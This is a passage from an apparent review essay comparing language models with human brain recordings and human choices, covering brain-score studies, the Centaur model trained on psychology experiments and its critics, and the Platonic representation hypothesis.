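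Pretraining also involves far more teachers. Each student in *Imprinting* learned from a single source with a consistent attitude, while pretraining text comes from millions of people, some cautious and some reckless, and one writer's habits have little effect on the whole model. A model can lower its loss by inferring which sort of person is writing, but it can learn about both attitudes this way without having a reason to adopt either. A closer test would train one model on correct science answers by cautious people and an otherwise identical model on correct answers by reckless people. Researchers still couldn't disable part of the writers' brains to see whether the model had copied it. The closest they can come is to record people's brain activity and compare it with activity in the model.

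## Comparisons with the brain during language

Most comparisons of this kind use brain recordings from people listening to stories or reading. In *Larger language models better align with neural representations of natural language* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026), ten epilepsy patients with electrodes on the surface of their brains listened to a 30-minute podcast of about 5,000 words, and language models processed a transcript. The researchers used regression to predict the signal at each electrode from a model's activity, and tested the predictions on held-out stretches of the podcast. They did this for every layer and for 161 moments, from two seconds before each word began to two seconds after, because some brain regions respond later than others. An electrode's brain score was the highest correlation between the predicted and actual signals across all layers and moments.

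Other researchers use functional MRI (fMRI), which measures blood flow throughout the brain but often takes only one image every two seconds. Magnetoencephalography (MEG) measures the brain's magnetic fields from outside the head and is much faster.

The most cited early study, by Schrimpf and colleagues in 2021, compared 43 models on three sets of recordings. Models that were better at predicting the next word also had higher brain scores, which the researchers took as evidence that people understand language by predicting it. In *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models*, Goldstein, Zada and colleagues (2022) found that a language model's representation of a word could predict brain activity up to 800 milliseconds before the listener heard the word. This activity looked like the brain's own prediction of the word. If brains and language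 models both learn by predicting words, similarities in their internal structure would be less surprising.

### Larger models predict better, up to a point

Hong and colleagues tested whether brain scores rise with model size, using models with 82 million to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). Four of them, from the GPT-Neo family, ranged from 125 million to 20 billion parameters and learned from the same text, so training data can't explain differences between them. The researchers analyzed 160 electrodes in eight of the patients, choosing electrodes whose signals tracked the words. At about a third of these electrodes, the three larger GPT-Neo models predicted activity significantly better than the smallest one.

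Across all the models, each tenfold increase in size raised the average score by roughly the same amount. The rise stopped at around 7 billion parameters, and a model with 66 billion did worse. Yet the larger models kept getting better at predicting the podcast's words. Hong and colleagues suggest that 5,000 words contain too few rare constructions for the largest models' extra knowledge to show. It's also possible that, beyond some point, models get better at predicting text by learning things that these brain signals don't reflect. The study's newest models date from 2023, so the study doesn't show what happens in much stronger ones.

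The trend survived when the researchers reduced every model's activity to 50 numbers per word, although the scores fell. Larger models therefore don't score higher just because they give the regression more numbers to work with. They also offer more layers from which to pick the best score, but this probably matters little, since neighbouring layers tend to score alike. The smallest GPT-Neo model also scored higher than an untrained copy of itself, a set of basic speech features, and GloVe, an older method that gives each word the same list of numbers in every sentence.

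### Neighbouring words, timing and position

The finding about upcoming words may have a simpler explanation. Suppose a listener hears "Sherlock Holmes". The numbers that represent "Holmes" also indicate that the previous word was probably "Sherlock", so a regression can use them to predict the brain's response to "Sherlock". The brain will then seem to have responded to "Holmes" before the listener heard it.

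Schönmann, Szewczyk and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Stimulus dependencies—rather than next-word prediction—can explain pre-onset brain encoding*, using MEG recordings of three people who each listened to about ten hours of Sherlock Holmes stories. They found both signs that Goldstein and colleagues had taken as evidence of prediction. A word's representation predicted brain activity before the word began, and did so better for words that were easy to guess. Both signs appeared again when the researchers replaced the brain recordings with the sound of the audiobook, which can't anticipate anything. The signs also remained after the researchers removed the part of each word's representation that linear regression could predict from the preceding word.

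In a second set of recordings, from 27 people listening to computer-generated speech, the advantage for easily guessed words was missing from both the sound and the brain activity, as one would expect if the sound had been producing it. Schönmann and colleagues accept that people anticipate words, because reading times and brain responses after a word both vary with how predictable it was. But they object that this method can't distinguish prediction by the brain from prediction by the regression.

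The link between a model's skill at next-word prediction and its brain score is also less certain than it looked in 2021. Hadidi and colleagues reanalysed the three datasets from that study, holding out whole passages or stories, and the correlation disappeared among models that take context into account. In one dataset, the highest-scoring layers of GPT2-XL changed from the early and late ones to the middle ones when the researchers kept passages together instead of splitting sentences at random.

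The researchers also measured how much of GPT2-XL's success in predicting brain responses simple features could account for. One baseline contained only the position of the words in the passage, sentence or story and the rate at which they arrived. For the short-passage dataset, they added GloVe word embeddings. These baselines accounted for more than 80% of the brain variance that GPT2-XL explained in each dataset. Adding GPT2-XL to the baseline significantly improved predictions for only about 3% of voxels in the passage dataset and 5% of electrodes in the sentence dataset.

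Some of that 80% may not be spurious. Meaning builds up as a sentence unfolds, so position partly tracks something the brain really does with language. The reanalysis also covers only three datasets, with five or ten people in each. Hadidi and colleagues note that studies with longer stories and more data often find that better text predictors have higher brain scores. In the podcast study, scores also rise this way before leveling off. But that study compared the language models with each simple feature separately, so it doesn't show how much those features would explain together.

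Learning from language seems to matter. Parra gave the same sentences to networks of similar design that had learned to fill in gaps in protein sequences. Their brain scores were at most 0.03, while the weakest model trained on text scored 0.23, so the architecture and gap-filling training are not enough to match the models trained on text.

### Do model layers match stages in the brain?

A language model transforms its input layer by layer, and the brain also processes speech in stages, from sounds to the meaning of a whole story. If the stages corresponded, early layers would best predict activity in regions that respond to sounds, and later layers activity in regions that combine information over longer stretches of speech. Several earlier studies reported patterns like this.

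*Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with fMRI recordings of 112 people listening to *The Little Prince*. Of the listeners, 49 heard it in English, 35 in Mandarin and 28 in French. The main model was multilingual BERT, which learns by filling in missing words. The researchers divided the brain into 416 regions and tested each regression on a held-out ten-minute part of the story.

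The model predicted activity across much of the brain in all three languages, and the regions overlapped substantially. The correlations were small, averaging no more than 0.04 in any large brain network. In most regions, most pairs of layers didn't differ significantly in how well they predicted activity. Each language had regions that one layer predicted best, but the best layers didn't follow a consistent progression from sound to meaning or match between languages. The layers' internal similarity fell steadily with the distance between them, so the features that predict brain activity apparently persist from layer to layer while much else changes.

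Much of what language models share with the brain may be the meanings of individual words. FastText, which like GloVe ignores context, predicted brain activity as well as BERT or better. But FastText and BERT differ in many ways besides context, so Yang and colleagues also compared BERT's last layer with its own input, where each word has a fixed representation. In English, the last layer predicted activity that the input did not in 46 regions, while the input added nothing to the last layer's predictions in any region. Context therefore helps, although less than one might expect from its importance to language models.

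The study also tested whether some layers predict the brain better than others because they are better at predicting words or because they compress information more. Neither measure varied across layers the way the brain score did. This is evidence against these two explanations, but not against the broader idea that the brain uses prediction. The study's design could also have hidden a hierarchy, because fMRI is slow, the story was simple, and BERT received only one sentence at a time, about 15 words on average.

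The faster electrode recordings do show some order in the smallest GPT-Neo model, where electrodes near the auditory areas matched earlier layers and frontal electrodes matched later ones. In the largest model, most electrodes matched the first quarter of the layers. Hong and colleagues recovered an ordering there by considering only electrodes that matched the first half, but the regions overlapped heavily. So the evidence for shared stages depends on the recording method and the model, and it is weaker in the largest model, which predicts text best.

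Shared content is a more modest possibility. Since a regression can amplify faint signals, a good brain score might come from details that hardly matter to the model. Lepori, Kay and Tuckute (2026), in *Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models*, checked this with fMRI recordings of eight people who heard 200 varied sentences. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's activity as a selection from a long list of features. Many of these features are interpretable, such as descriptions of places or informal talk about emotions, and the list runs from general features to very specific ones. The regressions relied disproportionately on the first 128 of about 32,000 features. In the language regions, then, the brain score comes largely from the main dimensions of the model's activity. (Each voxel pools hundreds of thousands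 of neurons, so finer similarities might not be visible.)

In one frontal region, however, the researchers could predict activity about as well from a single number, the sentence's average surprisal, which is higher when the model assigns its words lower probabilities. A model's score in that region may reflect little more than the extra effort people put into difficult sentences.

### L-PACT's stricter standard

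Jia (2026) proposes in *Do Language Models Align with Brains?* that a claim of alignment between a language model and the brain should have to pass four tests together. The framework, L-PACT, uses recordings from three public datasets, two made with implanted electrodes and one with MEG. Its controls include random features, model activity shifted in time, shuffled words and swapped layers. A model's result counts only if it beats the best-performing control.

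| Test | What the model must do | Apparent successes before the controls | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Predict new brain activity | 196 of 414 beat a simple baseline | 0 |
| Relations | Relate to the recording sites in the pattern that brain sites show among themselves | 1,224 of 2,304 had some similarity | 0 |
| Mechanism removal | Lose accuracy mainly on the matching brain response when one kind of information, such as surprisal, is missing | 2,710 of 4,320 showed a loss | 0 |
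| Reliability | Approach the agreement between brain recordings | 809 reached a quarter of it | 0 |

Jia combined the results into 146 overall comparisons, none of which passed any of the four tests. Jia also ran positive controls to check that the tests could be passed. A simulated signal passed all four. In one dataset, activity from one recording session matched the pattern in another session on all nine summary measures of the relations test. But in the podcast dataset, comparisons between different people's brains failed on all nine measures. No real recording has passed the complete set of tests, so it's unclear whether one human brain would count as aligned with another.

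The four zeros are not independent, because L-PACT accepts a result on mechanism removal only if the model has already passed the prediction test, and no model had. The relations test depended heavily on the MEG data, where only one recording session was suitable. That dataset also supplied 134 of the 146 overall comparisons. The models were small, with fewer than 2 billion parameters, and Jia used existing processed versions of the recordings.

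Some of the controls may also be too hard to beat. Yang and colleagues found that different layers predict the brain about equally well, so a control that swaps layers can retain most of the relevant information. A model that fails to beat it might still share a good deal with the brain. However, Jia reports that dropping any one type of control didn't produce an overall pass.

A more basic problem is that the models barely predicted the recordings even before the controls were applied, with only 35 of the 414 raw prediction scores above zero. Hong and colleagues obtained clear predictions from what appears to be the same podcast data, so the pipeline may have been poor at extracting the signal. L-PACT gives good reasons to distrust a raw score, but its negative result is weak evidence that models and brains have nothing in common.

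### Training a model to predict the brain badly

Brain scores and language ability can correlate because training improves both. In the commentary *Does the brain really know what word is coming next?*, Antonello (2026) argues that encoding studies need support from experiments that intervene. In *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, Merlin and Toneva (2026) intervened on a language model by reducing its brain score while trying to keep its text prediction intact, then measured the effect on its other language abilities.

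They started with three existing models: BERT, GPT-2 and a Llama model with a billion parameters. To each they attached a readout that predicts fMRI activity from the model's internal activity, and trained the two together on

$$L = 0.1\,L_{\text{text}} + 10\,L_{\text{brain}}$$

$L_{\text{text}}$ is the usual loss for predicting words, and $L_{\text{brain}}$ falls as the readout's predictions improve. Training adjusts the readout's weights to reduce $L_{\text{brain}}$, but the training signal's sign is reversed before it reaches the model. The model therefore changes in ways that make the readout's predictions worse, while $L_{\text{text}}$ preserves its ability to predict words. A comparison model was trained the same way but with the brain images in the wrong order, so there was no real link between text and brain activity for training to remove.

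The recordings came from eight people reading a chapter of *Harry Potter* and six reading stories from a radio programme. Merlin and Toneva kept only the cases where the brain score had fallen significantly but text prediction had not changed significantly. For BERT and *Harry Potter*, this left six of the eight readers. They then tested the models on more than 200 datasets covering grammar, meaning, reasoning and the structure of longer texts, using probes to read the answers from the models' internal activity.

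Overall, the models with lowered brain scores lost to the comparison models more often than they won. The difference was significant for BERT and Llama. For GPT-2, it was just short of significance on *Harry Potter* ($p = 0.055$) and inconsistent on the radio stories, where the training had lowered the brain score less. Averaged over all models and recordings, no single area of language showed a significant difference. These figures count how often one model beat the other, so they don't measure how much ability was lost.

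In the opposite experiment, the researchers trained models to predict brain activity better. These models outperformed the comparison models in every setting and the original models in most. The result against the original models is more informative, because training against scrambled brain images may itself have made the comparison models worse.

The intervention makes it harder to dismiss brain scores as a by-product unrelated to language ability. But it removes any information that helps to predict the recordings, and Hadidi and colleagues showed that much of this can be word meanings, timing and position. Many language tests need the same information. For instance, knowing where each word is helps a model label the subject of a sentence. Losing that information could therefore lower both brain scores and language test scores, even if the model never organised language as a brain does.

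The comparison model's training may also have been an easier task, because scrambled images have no stable relationship to the text and so left less to remove. A stronger control would train a model to remove something equally predictable but unrelated to the brain, such as word length. If that caused less damage, the evidence that brain-related information in particular matters would be much stronger. Because the tests used probes, a drop might also mean that the information had become harder to read out, while the model could still use it.

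Within each pair, the two models predicted the test text about equally well, but one predicted brain activity much better. So two models can imitate a modest amount of text about equally well without having a similar relationship to the brain. The losses within a pair might have differed on a far larger and more varied body of text.

### Understanding a story and wanting something

Almost all of this evidence comes from people taking in language. *Linguistics and human brain* (2026), a review of the field, notes that experiments largely restrict people to passive tasks such as reading and listening, with little work on conversation or on what speakers intend. Someone who hears that a clerk kept a stranger's money has to understand what happened, and may well disapprove, but doesn't have to decide what to do.

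Some of these comparisons are weakest on the subjects that matter more for human values. *Divergences between Language Models and Human Brains* found two main themes in the brain responses that a language model failed to predict, which were social and emotional intelligence and physical common sense. Fine-tuning GPT-2 XL on material about these themes improved its predictions, so the gap may partly reflect the limits of an old model. Lepori and colleagues found a group of voxels that responded to sentences about people and relationships. These voxels were mostly outside the core language regions, so an average score for those regions would largely miss them. In five of the eight participants, they clustered in an area that other studies associate with reasoning about what people think.

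Yang and colleagues found above-chance predictions in the amygdala and in the caudate and putamen, which are parts of the striatum. This result alone doesn't show shared values, because these structures contribute to understanding language as well as to emotion and learning from reward. The researchers connect the caudate and putamen with sequencing and meaning. The experiment did not separate the listeners' response to a word from how much they wanted what it described. Separating the two would require recordings of people who stand to gain or lose something by what they choose.

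## Models compared with people making decisions

In many psychology experiments, people gain or lose by what they choose. To imitate people in such experiments, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, further trained Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B on 10,681,650 choices that 60,092 people had made in 160 experiments. They call the collection of experiments Psych-101 and the resulting model Centaur. They also tested how well the model's internal activity predicted brain recordings before and after this training, which makes Centaur the most direct test so far of whether imitating human choices makes a model internally more like a person.

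### Training on ten million choices

The team wrote out each participant's session as text, with the instructions first and then every trial in order, and trained the model to predict each choice. They used the same imitation loss as in the wallet example, but counted only the tokens that recorded a choice. They trained with a form of LoRA, which added only 0.15% as many weights as the original model had. Most of what Centaur can do therefore comes from Llama's earlier training on text.

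The first test used the 10% of participants held out of the training data. The other tests used experiments that were not in Psych-101. The table gives the average loss per choice (negative log-likelihood), so lower is better.

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Cognitive models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar task, new cover story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
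| Choice among three options instead of two | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | None available |

A loss of 0.44 means that Centaur typically gave a probability of about 64% to the choice the person made, compared with 56% for Llama and 57% for the cognitive models. The cognitive models are sets of equations that psychologists have written for particular kinds of experiment, such as learning which option pays best. Centaur predicted choices better than these models in all but one experiment. It also predicted choices well in six experiments outside its training data, including one on moral dilemmas.

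The comparison is somewhat unfair to the cognitive models. Each used one set of parameters for everybody, whereas Centaur could use a person's earlier choices in its prompt to adjust to their habits. Researchers usually fit such models to each participant separately, as Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*. The transfer tests were even harder for the cognitive models, which kept the parameters fitted to the most similar experiment in the training data.

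### The two-step task

The new cover story in the table is for the two-step task, which psychologists use to study how people learn from reward. In the usual version, a player looking for treasure chooses between two rockets. Rocket A flies to the red planet 70% of the time and to the blue planet otherwise, and rocket B does the reverse. Each planet has two aliens, and the player picks one to trade with and receives either treasure or junk. Each alien's chance of giving treasure changes slowly, so the player has to keep learning.

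Suppose the player takes rocket A, happens to land on the blue planet, and gets treasure there. The simplest way to learn from this is to give the rocket the credit:

$$Q(A) \leftarrow Q(A) + \alpha\,\big(r - Q(A)\big)$$

$Q(A)$ is the estimated value of choosing rocket A, $r$ is 1 for treasure and 0 for junk, and $\alpha$ sets how fast the player learns. If every estimate starts at 0.5 and $\alpha$ is 0.5, finding treasure raises $Q(A)$ to 0.75, and the player takes rocket A again. Psychologists call this model-free learning because it uses no information about where the rockets usually go.

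A model-based player gives the alien the credit and then works out which rocket is more likely to lead back there:

$$Q(A) = 0.7\,V(\text{red}) + 0.3\,V(\text{blue})$$

$V$ is the value of the better alien on each planet. The blue planet is now worth 0.75 and the red one still 0.5, so rocket A is worth 0.575 and rocket B is worth 0.675. The player therefore switches to rocket B. This means the two kinds of learner make opposite choices after finding treasure by a rare route.

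People show both model-free and model-based patterns, and many mix the two. When Centaur played the game itself, its runs also ranged from purely model-free to purely model-based. The transfer test replaced the rockets with magic carpets but kept the same structure of probabilities and choices.

The task is useful here because it involves how a person values things as well as what they pick. The term $r - Q(A)$ is the reward-prediction error that certain dopamine neurons track. A model trained on this many reward-learning experiments is a good place to check whether imitation reproduces the internal process of valuation.

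### Predicting choices without the task

In *Groundbreaking New AI Trained on Psychology Studies Can Predict Human Behavior*, Whalen quotes Binz as saying that outside researchers need to validate Centaur. Several groups have tried, and most have been critical.

People often repeat their choices, so a model can predict many of them without working out what the experiment is about. Someone who has pressed the left button five times in a row, for example, will often press it again. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested whether Centaur does this on the four tasks where it had done best. They removed the instructions in one version, left only the record of choices in another, and replaced the instructions with an order to answer "J" every time in a third.

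Without instructions, or with the misleading ones, Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the cognitive models did on all four tasks. With only the record of choices, it did so on two. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur doesn't truly understand instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues. But the original instructions gave a significantly better fit than any altered version on every task, so Centaur does make some use of them. (Liu and Ding suggest that the original prompts may simply have looked more like its training data.)

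The misleading order to always press J is a weaker test than it seems. The prompt also included the person's earlier choices, which clearly showed that the person was not always pressing J. Anyone trying to predict that person's next choice would soon ignore the order too. A fairer test would give Centaur the same order without any human choices and ask it to make its own.

Xie and Zhu, in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, tested the effects of removing the task and the choice history from the prompt separately. Centaur beat the cognitive models even without the psychological task, and did worse than them on other tasks without the choice history. The second result is more damaging because it suggests that much of Centaur's advantage comes from the history. People do tend to repeat their choices, and the standard cognitive model of the two-step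 task includes a term for this. A model that uses repetition to predict choices has therefore learned something true about people's habits, but not necessarily anything about what they want.

### When the model makes its own choices

A model can predict a person's choices well one at a time and still behave very differently when it makes its own. Suppose a slot machine pays off 80% of the time for 50 rounds and 20% of the time for the next 50, while the machine beside it does the opposite. A player starts at the first machine, notices the change and switches once. The rule "repeat the previous choice" correctly predicts this player in 98 of the 99 rounds after the first, but a gambler who followed it would stay at the first machine even after its payoff rate dropped.

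Namazova and colleagues had Centaur play this game with its own choices fed back into its prompt. Centaur predicted a simulated learner's choices better than Llama did, but it adapted less clearly after the switch when it played for itself. In some runs it never changed machines, and in others it switched between the two as if choosing at random. Because the comparison data didn't come from people, this experiment doesn't directly measure a gap between Centaur and humans, but earlier studies found that people change machines within several rounds.

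Their other two tests used human data. In the horizon task, players take four assigned turns on two machines and then get either one free choice or six. People with six choices left are more willing to try the machine they know less about, because they will have time to use what they learn. Centaur's choices didn't show this effect, even though the task was in its training data. The third test was a card-sorting game in which players have to discover an unstated rule that later changes. Centaur wasn't trained on this game and made many more errors than people, both by sticking to old rules and by abandoning correct ones.

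Binz and colleagues had reported better results in their own simulations. On the horizon task, Centaur's average reward was 54.1 and people's was 52.8, and the two explored to a similar degree. The similar rewards are compatible with Namazova and colleagues' findings, since different strategies can earn about the same amount. The findings on exploration are harder to reconcile. Binz and colleagues estimated how much a bonus for information influenced each player, while Namazova and colleagues measured how often players took the better option as they had fewer choices left. It is unclear whether this difference in method explains the disagreement.

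Centaur also differs from people in memory. Bowers and colleagues (2025), in *Centaur: A model without a theory*, object that Centaur lacks the most basic limits of human cognition, so simple changes to an experiment or absurd instructions can make it behave in wildly implausible ways. Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, apply this objection to the two-step task. People can hold only about three or four items in mind, whereas the whole session stays available to Centaur in its prompt.

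This could affect the internal structure as well as behaviour. A person can't remember the last hundred trades with each alien, and so needs something like a running estimate of how good each alien is. Centaur can look up the trades each time, so it might reach the same choice without forming the running estimate that makes up the person's valuation.

Da Pelo and colleagues go further and score Centaur as lacking both kinds of learning in the two-step task, because its weights don't change during the game and it has no explicit step for combining route probabilities with the value of each planet. But they infer this from its architecture, and a network can revise an estimate in its activity while its weights stay fixed. Ruling that out would require examining Centaur's internal activity.

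They also tried to show that Centaur's success is easy to match. They gave general-purpose chatbots a file describing the two-step task and had them predict human choices, with losses of 0.54 to 0.58 compared with Centaur's 0.51. However, the file contained the outcome of each trial. When the researchers withheld the current outcomes, the losses for two of the chatbots rose to 0.67 and 0.69; random guessing would give 0.69. So this experiment provides little evidence about how hard it is to predict people's choices from the information they had.

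### Reworded moral scenarios

Most of Psych-101 is about learning and decision-making rather than morality. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) tested Centaur on 30 short moral scenarios from earlier studies. They changed the meaning of each scenario by altering a few words, sometimes just one letter. Each of 374 Americans who passed an attention check rated either the original or the reworded scenarios, from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical).

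| Scenario and change | People: before, after | GPT-4o-mini: before, after |
|---|---|---|
| Finds an expensive briefcase and tries to locate its *owner* → *key* | 3.4, −0.5 | 3.6, 3.7 |
| Cuts off an elder's beard to *shame* → *shave* him | −2.9, 0.5 | −3.9, −3.8 |
| Campaigns to release *wrongfully* → *rightfully* convicted prisoners | 2.6, −1.4 | 3.9, 3.8 |
| Sets traps to kill *stray cats* → *rats* | −2.8, 1.2 | −4.0, −1.6 |

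Most of these changes barely affected the responses of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. Centaur's responses changed more, but still less than people's. Rewording moved people's average rating of a scenario by 2.20 points, Centaur's by 1.25 and Llama's by 1.18. Centaur's ratings correlated with people's at 0.99 on the original scenarios and 0.61 on the reworded ones. Llama, which lacked Centaur's training on human choices, had a correlation of 0.64 on the reworded scenarios.

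The near-perfect score on the originals is less impressive than it looks because almost all of those scenarios, like the four acts earlier, are plainly good or plainly bad. The reworded scenarios fall nearer the middle of the scale, where a high correlation is harder to achieve because a model has to make finer distinctions. Some are also very odd, such as one in which someone closes a lift door before an elderly mosquito can get in, and it's unclear how that should be rated.

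Even so, a person who cares about the briefcase's owner has an obvious reason to react when the sentence no longer mentions the owner. The failures suggest that these models' ratings depended partly on words that usually accompany good or bad deeds. Better language models may well make fewer of these mistakes. The comparison with Llama is more relevant to Centaur, since it gives no sign that training Centaur to imitate ten million choices brought its moral judgements closer to people's.

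### Brain activity during the two-step task

These failures don't settle what Centaur's internal activity is like on tasks it predicts well. For their main neural test, Binz and colleagues used existing fMRI recordings of 94 people who each made about 300 choices in the two-step task. Some players were given the magic-carpet story and others were given abstract symbols. Centaur had not been trained on either version.

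The researchers gave Centaur and Llama a text version of each session and recorded the models' activity before every choice and after every outcome. They compressed this activity to the components that accounted for 95% of its variation. For each person and brain region, they fitted a regression on two blocks of scanning and used it to predict brain activity in the third. The regions were 100 areas of the cortex and some structures below it, and the final score was the average over all these regions.

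Da Pelo and colleagues found that Centaur's activity predicted the brain recordings better than Llama's at every layer they compared. Centaur's highest correlation was about 0.37, and the gap between the two models narrowed in the deeper layers. The internal quantities from a conventional cognitive model of the task did much worse than either. So training on choices alone, with no brain data, made the model's activity a better predictor of brain activity during choice.

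The gain was much smaller in the second test, which used brain scans of five people reading 1,000 six-word sentences. Averaged over layers, Centaur's correlation with brain activity was 0.007 higher than Llama's (95% confidence interval 0.0002 to 0.013), and the difference wasn't significant at any single layer. Binz and colleagues ran this test mainly to check whether training on experiments had damaged the match with brain activity in an unrelated setting, and found that it hadn't. The contrast between the two tests suggests that the training mostly improved the aspects of the model that relate to the experiments themselves.

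That could be valuation, but a two-step session also includes many events unrelated to value. The player sees rockets or carpets, presses a button, arrives somewhere and learns the outcome. Brain regions for vision and movement respond to these events whether or not the player cares about treasure. Llama receives the same text, so the mention of these events can't explain Centaur's advantage. But training may have led Centaur to represent them more distinctly, since predicting the next choice requires tracking which rocket flew where. Centaur also predicts button presses better, and activity in motor regions depends on which button the player presses.

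### How far an ordinary language model gets

A second analysis of these recordings shows how much a model can predict without training on choices. In *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders to break language models' activity into features, then grouped features that respond to similar material (270 groups in one model). They used the groups' activity to predict people's brain responses as they did the two-step task or listened to stories. The table gives the average correlations with the recordings.

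| Source of the predictions | Stories | Two-step task |
|---|---|---|
| Word2Vec, with fixed numbers for each word | 0.158 | 0.205 |
| BERT | 0.219 | 0.339 |
| Ordinary language-model activity | 0.367 | 0.341 |
| NeuroCogMap's groups | 0.407 | 0.355 |

The newer models score much higher than BERT on stories, but on the two-step task BERT comes within 0.016 of the best result. There is little reason to think BERT estimates how good each rocket is, but it can certainly distinguish a sentence about finding treasure from one about choosing a rocket. Word2Vec, which ignores context, gets more than half the best score on this task, presumably because the game's few recurring words are enough to identify many of the events.

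Sun and colleagues analysed only 10 of the participants and used a different procedure, so their scores aren't directly comparable with Centaur's. Still, the results suggest that a model can reach a correlation of around 0.34 without training on human choices, and probably without valuation. Only the amount by which Centaur outscores models like these needs explaining.

More encouragingly, the same study used a language model's internal activity to improve the standard cognitive model. The researchers looked for players whose choices the language model predicted better than the cognitive model did, and examined which groups of features were active in those cases. An AI system then used this information to propose changes to the cognitive model, such as letting the balance between the two kinds of learning vary with uncertainty. On two new sets of players, the changes improved the Akaike information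 criterion (a measure of fit that penalises extra parameters, where lower is better) from 268.8 to 262.5 and from 478.3 to 466.0. Changes based on behaviour alone gave 268.7 and 473.5. The gains are small, but they suggest that the language model's activity contained some information about how people choose that the AI system had not found in the choices themselves.

Da Pelo and colleagues give a different reason for caution about neural scores. They showed chatbots an example of typical activity in 14 brain regions and asked them to write down the activity for each decision in the two-step task. The answers correlated with the real recordings at 0.86 to 0.93, far above Centaur's scores, but on a much easier test. Some regions are reliably more active than others throughout the task, so a chatbot can do well by repeating roughly the same profile every time. Centaur's score depends on predicting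 how each region changes from one moment to the next, and the chatbot experiment doesn't show that this is easy.

### People and reasoning models learning new games

*Reason to Play* (Botos, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compared models with people in a richer setting. In a scanner, 32 people learned to play simple video games without being told the rules. They saw coloured squares on a grid and had to find out which ones to collect, push or avoid. Eight reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, played the same games from text descriptions. Unlike Centaur, these models had no special training on human choices.

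The models learned at a pace similar to people's. The distribution of steps that DeepSeek V4-Pro needed for its first win on a level was 0.28 from the human distribution on the researchers' scale, compared with 3.07 and 3.22 for two reinforcement-learning systems that had to learn each game from scratch. After a first win, though, people took a median of 32 steps to win again, while the models took 45 to 88. The smaller models often repeated their first winning route exactly, even after describing a shorter one.

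For the brain comparison, the researchers used 21 of the players and gave each model the same observations the player had received. They recorded the model's activity before it wrote anything. Their regression controlled for button presses, the game and level, and the passage of time. The reasoning models' activity still predicted brain activity roughly ten times as well as the reinforcement-learning systems did. The best correlations, in visual areas, were only 0.07 to 0.10, but they were more than six times as high as those from untrained networks of the same design.

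In further tests, adding hints about the rules to the prompt or cutting the record of past observations to a tenth of its length made little difference to the brain scores, but shuffling the order of the models' activity lowered them substantially. Botos and colleagues conclude that the match between models and brains reflects the current state of the game rather than learning or planning. This is partly because their design gave the models no chance to reason before the recording. The model that best predicted brain activity was not the one that learned most like a person.

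### Tracking events or valuing outcomes?

The evidence so far suggests that better tracking of task events explains most of the neural match. The games study is the most direct evidence for this, and BERT's score on the two-step recordings also supports it. Centaur's advantage over Llama is the part that might reflect human-like valuation, but averaging it over the whole brain is a poor test of that. The cognitive model, whose few numbers are explicit estimates of value, did much worse than Centaur on that average. If valuation accounted for most of the score, it should have done reasonably well.

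A better test would keep the outcome the same and vary what the player expected. Suppose a player gets treasure from an alien with an estimated value of 0.8, and later from one with an estimated value of 0.2. The screen shows the same result both times, but the prediction error is 0.2 the first time and 0.8 the second. Researchers could look only at outcomes with treasure, remove the effects of button presses and location, and test whether Centaur still predicts activity in the striatum better than Llama and BERT do. If it did, that would be good evidence that imitating choices had given Centaur something like the player's estimates of value.

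Even then, Centaur might use those estimates only as facts about the player that help predict the next choice, and not to guide any choice of its own.

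## Do independently trained models converge?

BERT had no training on people's choices, yet it predicted brain activity during the two-step task almost as well as much newer models did. One explanation for similarities like this is that any system that learns enough about the world may end up representing it in roughly the same way, whatever its training data and purpose. Brains and language models could then resemble each other even without imitation.

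### The Platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposed that neural networks approach a shared statistical model of reality as they improve. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. In this analogy, pictures and text are the shadows, and networks gradually learn to represent the reality that produces them.

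The original evidence came mostly from vision and language models. Among 78 vision models, those that solved more of a standard set of visual tasks also resembled each other more. Huh and colleagues then gave 1,024 Wikipedia images to vision models and the images' captions to language models, and measured how much each image's ten nearest neighbours overlapped with its caption's. Language models that predicted text better agreed more with vision models. The agreement reached only 0.16 out of 1, compared with about 0.01 by chance, and Huh and colleagues left open whether that is a lot or a little. They also confirmed an earlier finding that networks trained only on text arrange colours roughly as human perception does.

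"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" gives three reasons to expect convergence. Fewer representations work for a network that has to perform many tasks than for a network with only one. A larger network is more likely to find the best representation, if there is one. And training favours simple solutions, which should keep large networks from learning elaborate and idiosyncratic ones.

For an idealised case, they also derive what the shared representation would be. Suppose a network learns to tell whether two observations $a$ and $b$ occurred close together. In the best solution, the similarity between their representations is

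$$\langle f(a), f(b)\rangle = \log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)} + c$$

where $P(a,b)$ is the probability that they occur together and $c$ is a constant. If rain appears in 10% of scenes, umbrellas in 5% and both in 4%, the ratio is 8 and its logarithm is 2.1. If every scene has exactly one picture and exactly one description, these probabilities are the same for pictures and for text, so both kinds of network learn the same similarities.

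Real pictures and descriptions don't pair up like this. A caption leaves out most of what a photograph shows, and it's hard to convey "I believe in the freedom of speech" in a photograph, an example Huh and colleagues credit to a reviewer. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) raises the same problem and adds that a table of probabilities isn't a representation, so representations can't literally converge to it.

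### Correcting for chance

Chance CKA scores rise with the number of dimensions and the number of layers searched, so a trend with model size may be partly an artefact. Gröger and colleagues corrected the original comparison as follows:

1. Compute the similarity for every pair of layers in the two models and keep the highest score, $s$.
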